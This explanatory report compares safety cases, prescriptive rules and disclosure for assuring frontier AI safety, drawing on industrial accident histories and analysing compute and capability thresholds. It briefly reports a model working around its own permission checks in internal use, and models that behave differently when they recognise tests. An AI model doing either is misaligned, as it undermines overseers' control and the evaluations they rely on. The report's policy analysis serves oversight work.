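# Safety cases, prescriptive requirements and disclosure as ways of assuring AI safety

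## Three ways to show a decision-maker that an AI system is safe enough

Assurance is a decision-maker's justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For advanced AI, the decision-maker is whoever can allow, restrict or stop the system, such as a company board, a regulator or a minister. The grounds for that confidence take three main forms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. A prescriptive requirement is a rule, set in advance, about what a developer must do or what limit it must not exceed. Disclosure means giving the public or an authority the facts about a system, its risks and its safeguards, without having to prove that the system is safe.

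A board or regulator may have to decide whether a developer can release a new model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several large developers faced this decision in 2025 and released their models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 provides a later example. A system card is a document that a developer issues with a model to report its tests, abilities and safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed this threshold.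 The company treated the model as if it had, added protections, judged the remaining risk low but not negligible, and released the model in September 2026.

### The model, the tests and the setting

Mythos 5.1 was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. Developers train such a model by having a computer adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. The number of computing operations this takes is called training compute. Developers can estimate it before training begins, which helps anyone who wants to know early which projects to watch. But training compute only loosely tracks a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing while the model is in use.

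Developers run capability evaluations, which test performance on particular tasks, to learn what a model can do. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology exercises about acquiring a pathogen, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company regards any score above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that included images, the model scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. In another test, it had to provide DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, and it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

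Red-teaming is less structured: people act as attackers and look for weaknesses or harmful uses that a fixed test would miss. The biology experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading specialist. Clean results from either method are limited evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team can find no problems in a system that is still dangerous, and that models now more often recognise when they are being tested.

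A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter on harmful requests or protection of the weights against theft. Safeguards can also make a system less useful to ordinary users. When Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, in June 2026, its service passed certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and the company accepted that this would also affect some legitimate scientific work. Two months later it loosened the biology filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology-related requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%.

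The weapon example concerns misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and the model helps. In misalignment, the model itself tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Evidence about one danger is of little use in judging the other. For example, a filter on questions about pathogens doesn't stop a model from working around its own permission checks, which Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 doing in rare cases during internal use. In the system card that reports this, the company also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

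Nobody can judge whether a model is safe enough without also knowing the setting in which it will be used. With internal use, only the developer's staff can reach the model, so the outside novice is a threat only if someone steals the weights, but misalignment remains a risk. With public release through an online service, the developer keeps the weights and can monitor traffic, tighten filters or close accounts. Once the developer releases the weights themselves, anyone can download the model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Developers can also choose intermediate settings. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offered the first to the general public with strict filters and the second to vetted people and organisations with some of those filters relaxed.

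### What lands on the desk

A safety case gives the decision-maker a claim and the reasons for it, so a reviewer who disagrees can point to the step that fails. The claim might be that the model, offered through an online service with a named set of filters, poses no unacceptable risk of helping a novice obtain a weapon. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case for an imaginary model and defines an unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The sketch relies on the model being too weak to do serious harm. A developer could hardly have made that argument for Mythos 5.1, given scores like those above, and would have had to argue from the filters, the vetting of users and the security of the weights. It would also have had to explain why the virology results no longer matter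 with these protections in place.

With a prescriptive requirement, the decision-maker receives a record of compliance. Suppose a regulator had turned Anthropic's 0.80 mark into a rule that no model scoring above it may go on general release without a specified filter. The developer would submit the scores and proof that the filter is running, and an inspector would check both. Nobody would have to debate whether the risk is acceptable, because the regulator settled that when it wrote the rule. But the outcome would depend heavily on the choice of test. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the mark on the virology exercises but fell short of even the "low concern" level on the DNA-screening test, so a rule based on DNA screening would have allowed its release without the filter. Anthropic now doubts that results on that test indicate whether a design would work biologically and plans to retire it, but a regulator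 that had written the test into law would still be collecting the scores.

A disclosure duty produces a document like the system card, which has more than 200 pages of scores, expert ratings, safeguards and company judgements. Readers have to work out for themselves whether the system is "safe enough". One reader, MCNAIR, published an independent assessment of the public evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the scarce specialists needed for a novel weapon, which Anthropic had concluded it could not. Among other things, MCNAIR considered how far that conclusion depended on evaluations that need a lot of human labour, but the model had already been released by the time the assessment appeared. Readers may also get an incomplete text. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that developers often publish their safety protocols in redacted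 form.

### Four questions that separate the forms

Buhl and colleagues distinguish safety cases by their focus on an outcome, which is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A collection of relevant facts is not a safety case, and neither is a checklist of good practice, even a complete one. Four questions show what this means for the decision-maker.

| | Safety case | Prescriptive requirement | Disclosure |
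|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as safe enough? | The developer makes the argument; the decision-maker accepts or rejects it | The rule-writer, in advance | The developer, by choosing to release |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The developer, who must show that the system is safe | The developer, but only for compliance | Anyone who believes the system is dangerous |
| What if the document is missing or unconvincing? | No permission, provided the decision-maker can refuse it | Missing proof is a breach; proof of compliance is enough even if the rule is a poor one | A missing document may breach a duty; an unconvincing one brings criticism |
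| Who checks it? | Expert reviewers, then the decision-maker | An inspector or auditor with a fixed standard | Whoever chooses to read it |

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a system is safe, as with CB-1. Under a safety case, doubt counts against release, because Buhl and colleagues assume the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Under disclosure, doubt favours the developer, because a critic has to show that the system is dangerous, largely from data the developer selected. The writer of a prescriptive rule has to guess in advance how the test will relate to the harm, and the developer has no duty to revisit that guess.

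Companies can choose to be cautious, as Anthropic did when it treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, but the choice is still theirs. On the separate question of novel weapons, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. How much uncertainty in such a judgment should block a release depends on how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' answers to that question before release.

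The consequences of submitting an inadequate safety document depend more on the regulator's powers than on the document's format. Buhl and colleagues describe how regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve a safety case before licensing an operator to build or run a facility. They also discuss a weaker version for AI, in which developers would submit safety cases to a regulator with no formal power to penalise them or restrict deployment. The regulator could learn a good deal from these safety cases, but they would have the same effect on a system's release as disclosure.

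The power to refuse is also of little use if reviewers approve everything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what the developer already wanted to do. Rules are less prone to this problem because they are usually public, short and clear-cut, so outsiders can see whether the inspector applied them. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and accepting it takes judgement. Buhl and colleagues concede that inadequate safety cases will sometimes pass. Their main argument for safety cases is that developers know far more about their systems than regulators do, and a safety case makes developers responsible for finding out what adequate safety would take.

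### How the forms mix

Most real arrangements combine these approaches. A threshold can trigger more demanding requirements, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI's models approached the framework's "high" capability threshold for biology in June 2025, the company set out stronger safeguards and wider testing. A threshold could also trigger a duty to make a safety case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments start with a simple rule requiring companies to give notice of large training runs. This could grow into a duty to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and later into a requirement for a regulator's approval before training starts.

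A developer can also publish its safety case, which gives outsiders an argument to challenge as well as facts to read. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which favours a "trust but verify" approach, covers safety cases in its discussion of transparency.

Some combinations of these approaches lose what made each one useful. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is meant to fit its argument to the particular system. They also object that much of the AI literature treats a safety case as a document for the day of release, whereas in established safety engineering the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the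 evidence. A board that first sees a safety case when the model is finished can ask for more filters, but by then it is late to ask for different training.

A safety case is easy to confuse with a safety framework, which is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier models. A framework typically lists capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and these policies have informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. A safety case, by contrast, concerns one system in one setting. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and fall under the same framework, but they would need different arguments, one about filters that apply to the general public and the other about how well the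 company vets the people for whom it relaxes those filters.

In either case, Buhl and colleagues require the safety case to justify the company's framework as well as show that the company followed it. This means explaining why the thresholds are set where they are, and why a model is safe enough to release in that way if it stays below them, or if it exceeds them but has the prescribed safeguards.

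## What other industries learned from rules, safety cases and public disclosure

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries followed, often after disasters that had happened under detailed rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that critics thought those rules gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. Rules, safety cases and disclosure have all been used for decades, but their effects are hard to judge because major accidents are rare and a country that rewrites its regulations after one usually changes much else at the same time.

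### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and 167 people died in the disaster. Energy Voice recounts that the government department that oversaw safety on the platform also oversaw oil production, which some people saw as a conflict of interest. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. One transferred responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and another required a safety case for every installation.

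Under the regulations of 1992, an operator had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted. By March 1995, HSE's reviewers had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent it, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995). One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

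It is less clear whether all this saved lives. HSE compared the risk estimates in 13 safety cases before and after the operators' planned improvements. Expected deaths across these installations fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for most of the drop. These were the operators' own forecasts, some for unfinished work, and HSE warned that other regulations and ordinary commercial changes probably contributed. When researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed 21 companies for HSE, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. The two influences are hard to separate, since a company that acted on the report in 1991 may have been preparing for the regulations it recommended.

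The offshore industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995. Of about 1,100 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. More than one in five wrongly thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, which suggests that the documents had not reached all the workers they were meant to protect.

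Peter Wilkinson, who worked in HSE's offshore division from 1991 to 2001, points out that Cullen wanted both safety cases and rules, and that Britain adopted both. A 1989 rule had already dealt with emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, and by March 1996 the government had made four new sets of offshore regulations in response to the inquiry, according to Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament. Some managers told the Aberdeen researchers that they feared these supporting rules would weaken the safety case by bringing back prescription.

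### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that came from the aircraft's original design and later modifications. The aircraft's safety case, completed only the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the official review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

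*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave for the UK government, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, and called the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), described how it came about. The ministry outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few of them knew that the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, with 40% of the risks still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230. These failures reflected a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years.

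Haddon-Cave notes that Cullen had already heard of much the same faults at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. Witnesses complained that outside consultants wrote safety cases, and that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method. The review recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and a new name, "risk cases", to stop authors from assuming at the outset that the aircraft was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The finding that a better safety case would have saved XV230 is persuasive, since the leak and the hot pipe could have been found. But Haddon-Cave also says that bad safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security, so the ministry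 would have had less reason to feel reassured about the Nimrod if it had had no safety case at all.

### Does the form invite the failure?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases have problems that better workmanship would not fix. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines the method in general, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarizes the main objections to it. One is confirmation bias: people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to pass over evidence that it isn't. The pressure to do so is worse when they write the argument after the design is finished, because serious flaws are then expensive to fix. Another objection is that once the document becomes the goal, nobody uses it to change the system.

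In a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson contrasted this with prescription. Someone who must follow a set process doesn't choose what to tell the regulator and so, on this view, has no chance to leave out bad news.

Tracy White, who had written a number of safety cases, replied on the same list that authors do set out to show that a system is safe, but can claim only what the evidence supports. This reply seems inadequate, because confirmation bias affects which evidence people look for. Wilkinson makes the better argument that British and Australian regulators challenge the operator's case precisely because its author is biased, and that Leveson's paper gives them too little attention. The safety case is then only as good as the regulator's staff. Hawkins would start earlier, by having authors look for reasons why each claim might be false before they build the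 next part of the argument on it.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that the paper gives no source for this and that published North Sea figures don't support it.

Neither side has good data. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found almost no serious research on whether safety cases are worth their cost, though all three work on safety cases at the University of York and had good reason to find some. The main study they identified relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and other accounts of successful projects were detailed anecdotes. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare methods. Habli and colleagues consider confirmation bias a credible worry, but reject the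 premise that companies only write safety cases at the end of a project. They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence of their value.

The strongest evidence Wilkinson cites is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. Vectra found good support for the claim that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. It found mixed views on whether safety cases improve a company's safety culture.

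### When the rules fail, and when people fail to apply them

The United States kept a largely prescriptive system for offshore drilling. On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well reached the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission that investigated faulted both the rules and the agency that applied them, the Minerals Management Service.

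The clearest gap in the rules concerned the negative pressure test. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches whether oil or gas flows in, which would mean that the cement at the bottom has failed. At Macondo the readings were bad, but the crew and BP's managers on the rig found reasons to accept them. No federal rule required the test or explained how to interpret it, so an inspector checking compliance would have found no violation in the way they handled it.

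A different weakness was that the agency waived an existing rule with little scrutiny. Federal rules normally required the plug meant to seal the well to sit within 1,000 feet of the seabed. BP asked to place it about 3,300 feet below the seabed, which meant first removing much of the heavy drilling fluid that was holding back the oil and gas. An agency official approved the exception on the day BP applied. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. It also collected the government's revenue from drilling, which created much the same conflict of interest that Britain had removed after Piper Alpha.

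The commission found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This counts against Leveson's claim about accident rates, but it doesn't show that safety cases prevent disasters. Most of these deaths came from everyday accidents, and Wilkinson warns that figures for ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. The commission nevertheless recommended that the United States add something like the North Sea safety case to its rules.

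Aviation is the best example of prescriptive requirements working. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs must meet 71 objectives. Rushby (2016) concluded that the approach "seems to work", since no aircraft incident had come from badly written code. Several had come from faulty requirements, where the software correctly followed a specification that was wrong.

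The Boeing 737 MAX had that kind of fault. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the single sensor MCAS relied on gave false readings. The software repeatedly forced the nose down, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

Federal rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing assessed how dangerous an MCAS malfunction would be, and that assessment determined how strictly the rule applied. The company assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, so it rated the malfunction below catastrophic, which made a single sensor acceptable. The investigation by the US House transportation committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and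 had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Some of them knew about the simulator result and didn't report it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. So people failed in applying the rules, but the rules also left a lot to their judgement, and FAA officials maintained afterwards that the aircraft had complied. The case casts doubt on Leveson's view that a set process prevents confirmation bias, because Boeing followed a set process and its hazard rating still relied on an optimistic guess about pilots. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and tightened the FAA's control over the employees who act for it.

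Japan's nuclear industry is a similar cautionary example. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how plant operators and officials overlooked uncomfortable facts before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while formal compliance procedures continued as usual.

### When published facts change behaviour

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress gave Americans a right to know about toxic chemicals near their homes. A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size had to report each year how much of several hundred listed chemicals they released, but the law didn't require them to release less. The government published the figures for each plant.

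Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade. Investors seem to have played a part. James Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

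But companies measured or estimated their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the large declines companies reported didn't always show up in the air. A plant also disappears from the data for a chemical when it drops below the reporting threshold, even if it still releases some. Bennear (2008) found that this could account for as much as 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by less than the headline figure.

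In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil tried to explain why some disclosure laws change behaviour and others only produce paperwork. In their account, people must get the facts in a usable form when they are already making a decision, and the organisation that disclosed the facts must then notice what people do and have a reason to respond. A restaurant hygiene grade posted in the window meets both conditions, because a diner who sees a C eats elsewhere and the owner loses money. A long technical report that few people open doesn't meet the first condition.

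Even the evidence for restaurant grades has weakened. In an influential study of Los Angeles, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) credited the grades with a fall of about 20% in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data and found that a salmonella outbreak in southern California before the grades were introduced had distorted the comparison. Once they allowed for the outbreak, they found no clear health benefit. Fung, Graham and Weil may still be right about what disclosure needs in order to work, but one of their best examples now offers their theory little support.

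Aviation uses a different kind of disclosure. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that such warnings would reach other airlines.

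Pilots, controllers and mechanics report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and alerts those who can fix them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The system has collected well over a million reports. Nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports on a hazard doesn't show how common it is. But people use it to admit mistakes that they would be unlikely to put in a public register under their own names. The Toxics Release Inventory relies on embarrassment, which would ruin a system like this by discouraging people from reporting.

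### A natural experiment with plans

Bennear (2007) also compared similar manufacturing plants with and without a legal duty to plan, a kind of comparison that research on safety cases lacks. During the 1990s, 14 American states required plants to study their own use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it. The laws didn't limit pollution or prescribe a technology, and most didn't require a plant to carry out its plan. Bennear used inventory data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in states with and without such a law, before and after it took effect.

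Plants that had to plan cut their reported releases by roughly 30% more than the others, and they were more likely to change their production processes to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years. One plausible explanation is that plants found the cheap improvements when they first planned and had fewer left to find later.

This is the best evidence that making companies analyse their own risks can change what they do, even when nobody tells them what to conclude. It fits Vectra's finding that some offshore companies had never looked so closely at their own operations. But unlike with a safety case, no official had to decide whether the plant was safe enough, and the outcome was a quantity that plants could measure every year, whereas nobody can count averted catastrophes that way. Bennear also had to rely on the same self-reported data that the 2008 study later questioned.

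### What is different about AI

Older industries learned much of this from accidents. HSE could check operators' risk estimates against the history of offshore fires and collisions. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so there is almost nothing to check a developer's estimate of a one-in-ten-million risk against. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposes a system for reporting harmful incidents, which would build a record of smaller failures. It also describes the science of AI evaluation as immature, so tests can't yet make up for the missing history.

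AI also changes faster than the technologies these regimes covered. More than seven years passed between Piper Alpha and the date when every British installation needed an accepted safety case, and the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to write. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after about three months. Users can also make an AI model more capable after release by giving it better tools and instructions, whereas a platform's steel ages slowly. Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case allows for a year of expected improvements. If the model improves beyond that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

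The last difference, that an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, has few precedents. A faulty fuel pipe leaks whether or not an inspector is present. The nearest parallel is probably Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell a test from real use without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer could report misleading results. Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers, therefore had to judge how much the tests of the model's stealth and awareness of its own situation proved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's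 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how they also searched for counterclaims and developed three arguments against the company's conclusion.

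## Writing a threshold that triggers a requirement

The rule against single points of failure would have stopped Boeing from relying on one sensor for MCAS, but it applied in full only to malfunctions rated catastrophic, and Boeing did the rating. Many safety rules similarly impose a duty only once something crosses a threshold. For an AI model, the threshold might be an amount of training compute or a test score, and the duty might be to add safeguards, admit outside reviewers or stop. The drafter has to make sure that the threshold covers dangerous systems and that the company that would bear the duty can't argue that its system falls below it.

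### From a harm to a number

The drafter starts by naming a specific harm. "Biological misuse" is too vague to test for, so the drafter might instead write "a person with an undergraduate science degree uses the model to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people", which specifies who gets the help and how much help is too much. Nobody can measure that harm in advance, so the drafter chooses a measurable proxy, such as a score on a virology exercise, and sets the threshold low enough to leave time to act.

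The rule must also specify what the developer has to do when the threshold is reached. "The developer shall take appropriate measures" leaves every decision to the developer, so the rule should name a specific step, such as "The developer shall not offer the model outside the company until its filter has passed the following test." A developer's voluntary promise to take a named step if a model reaches a capability threshold is called an if-then commitment. Finally, the drafter has to decide who measures and when. A test just before public release comes too late if the danger comes from the developer's own staff using the model for months beforehand.

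Company frameworks often leave these steps unfinished. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. They looked for paired indicators, one for the level of danger and one for how well the safeguards work. If the danger indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard indicator must reach its own, or development or deployment pauses. The median framework scored 18%. Many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition, and most companies promised only that they "may consider" significant steps such as a pause.

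A drafter can attach the line to four different things. The examples here are illustrations, not existing rules.

| Line drawn on | Example of a trigger | When the number is available |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | Before training starts |
| Measured capability | A score above 0.80 on a virology exercise | Once there is a model to test |
| Estimated risk | More than a one-in-a-million chance per year of 1,000 deaths | After analysts have combined evidence on the model, its users and its safeguards |
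| Specified safeguards | Testers get past the filter in under 500 hours | Once the filter exists |

### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on training compute, with the EU using 10²⁵ operations and California 10²⁶. A developer can work out the figure in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would take 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An inspector can check the developer's figure against chip purchases and electricity use, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. The threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such runs.

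Both thresholds date from 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the strongest public model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the lower threshold covered the best models of the day. The higher threshold appeared in an American executive order that year, when no known model had reached it. Bengio and colleagues think the largest runs have probably passed it since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. On the same assumptions about speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

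A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. If *r* is 3, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. A developer could then reach it while staying far below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

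Threefold is close to a 2024 estimate of 2.83 times a year, as reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Most more recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years for an ability that took 10²⁶ | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
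|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end, Epoch AI) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| 3× (older rate) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years 1 month |
| 10× (best guess, Epoch AI) | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50× (high end, Epoch AI) | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

The best guess is that the training compute needed for the ability falls below even the EU's threshold within a year. Most legislatures need longer than that to amend a statute.

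The rate is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold when it tracks individual models, but the results range from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure by giving some capability levels more weight than others; the median in the same data is 16-fold. The estimates are uncertain partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers fit their trends to a handful of models.

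The bottom row of the table is also open to doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is right, a rate measured at the frontier will overstate what someone can do with a thousandth of the compute. But the underlying experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the result depends on extrapolating them to runs 100,000 times larger.

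A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many models. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, so a threshold that once covered one or two exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. Suppose a frontier training run uses 10²⁶ operations today. In two years, on these trends, a frontier run will use 2.5 × 10²⁷, while matching today's abilities will take only 10²⁴. A regulator that wants to keep covering models with those abilities will have to lower its threshold a hundredfold, and will then have to oversee everyone who trains a model using between 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

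A compute threshold eventually stops working. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that falling compute needs would let people train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that compute rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one.

The drafter also has to define which compute counts. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. A rule that counts only the final run would leave out the compute used to train the larger model. It may also leave out compute used to refine a model after its initial training.

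These faults matter less if a developer whose model crosses the threshold only has to notify the regulator and test the model, because a false alarm then creates only that extra work. They matter far more if a model below the threshold is exempt from every other check.

### Measured capability

A threshold based on tests of what a model can do tracks the harm more closely, but the score depends on how hard the testers try. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Testers might prompt the model to reason step by step, let it make many attempts and keep the best, give it software tools, or train it further on the task. If they make little effort, a low score may reflect that more than the model's ability, and a determined attacker will try harder than they did.

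A capability threshold therefore needs a safety margin. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had one in 2023. The margin was measured in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. The tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If a developer tests every time effective compute quadruples, and a model just misses the warning line at one test, its effective compute can quadruple before the next test without reaching the dangerous level.

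The 2023 policy also fixed the evaluations in advance and required teams to run a full round of them every three months and to use 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a requirement that its developers make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It replaced the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer with general requirements to match the effort of a realistic attacker and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It also extended the interval between rounds to six months.

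Anthropic's reasons are good. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, preset tests could miss new dangers, and the three-month deadline had pushed teams to prioritize how often they tested over how well. The company also admitted that the science of evaluation wasn't advanced enough to set a precise buffer. A sixfold buffer would have needed constant attention anyway. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, and developers use up the buffer in five to six months.

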